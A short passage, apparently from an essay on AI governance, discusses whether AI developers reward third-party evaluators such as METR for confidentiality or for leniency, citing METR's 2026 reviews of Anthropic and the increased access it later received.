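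The remaining disagreement is about which evaluators developers reward with more access. If they reward those that keep secrets, building trust is worth the effort, but if they reward those that go easy on them, each increase in access makes the next report less useful. METR's record with Anthropic is mildly encouraging. In May 2026 METR called one of Anthropic's conclusions inadequately supported, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. But METR had also agreed that the risk was very low, as it had in its earlier reviews. Nobody yet knows how much access an evaluator would keep after reporting that a developer's risk was too high.
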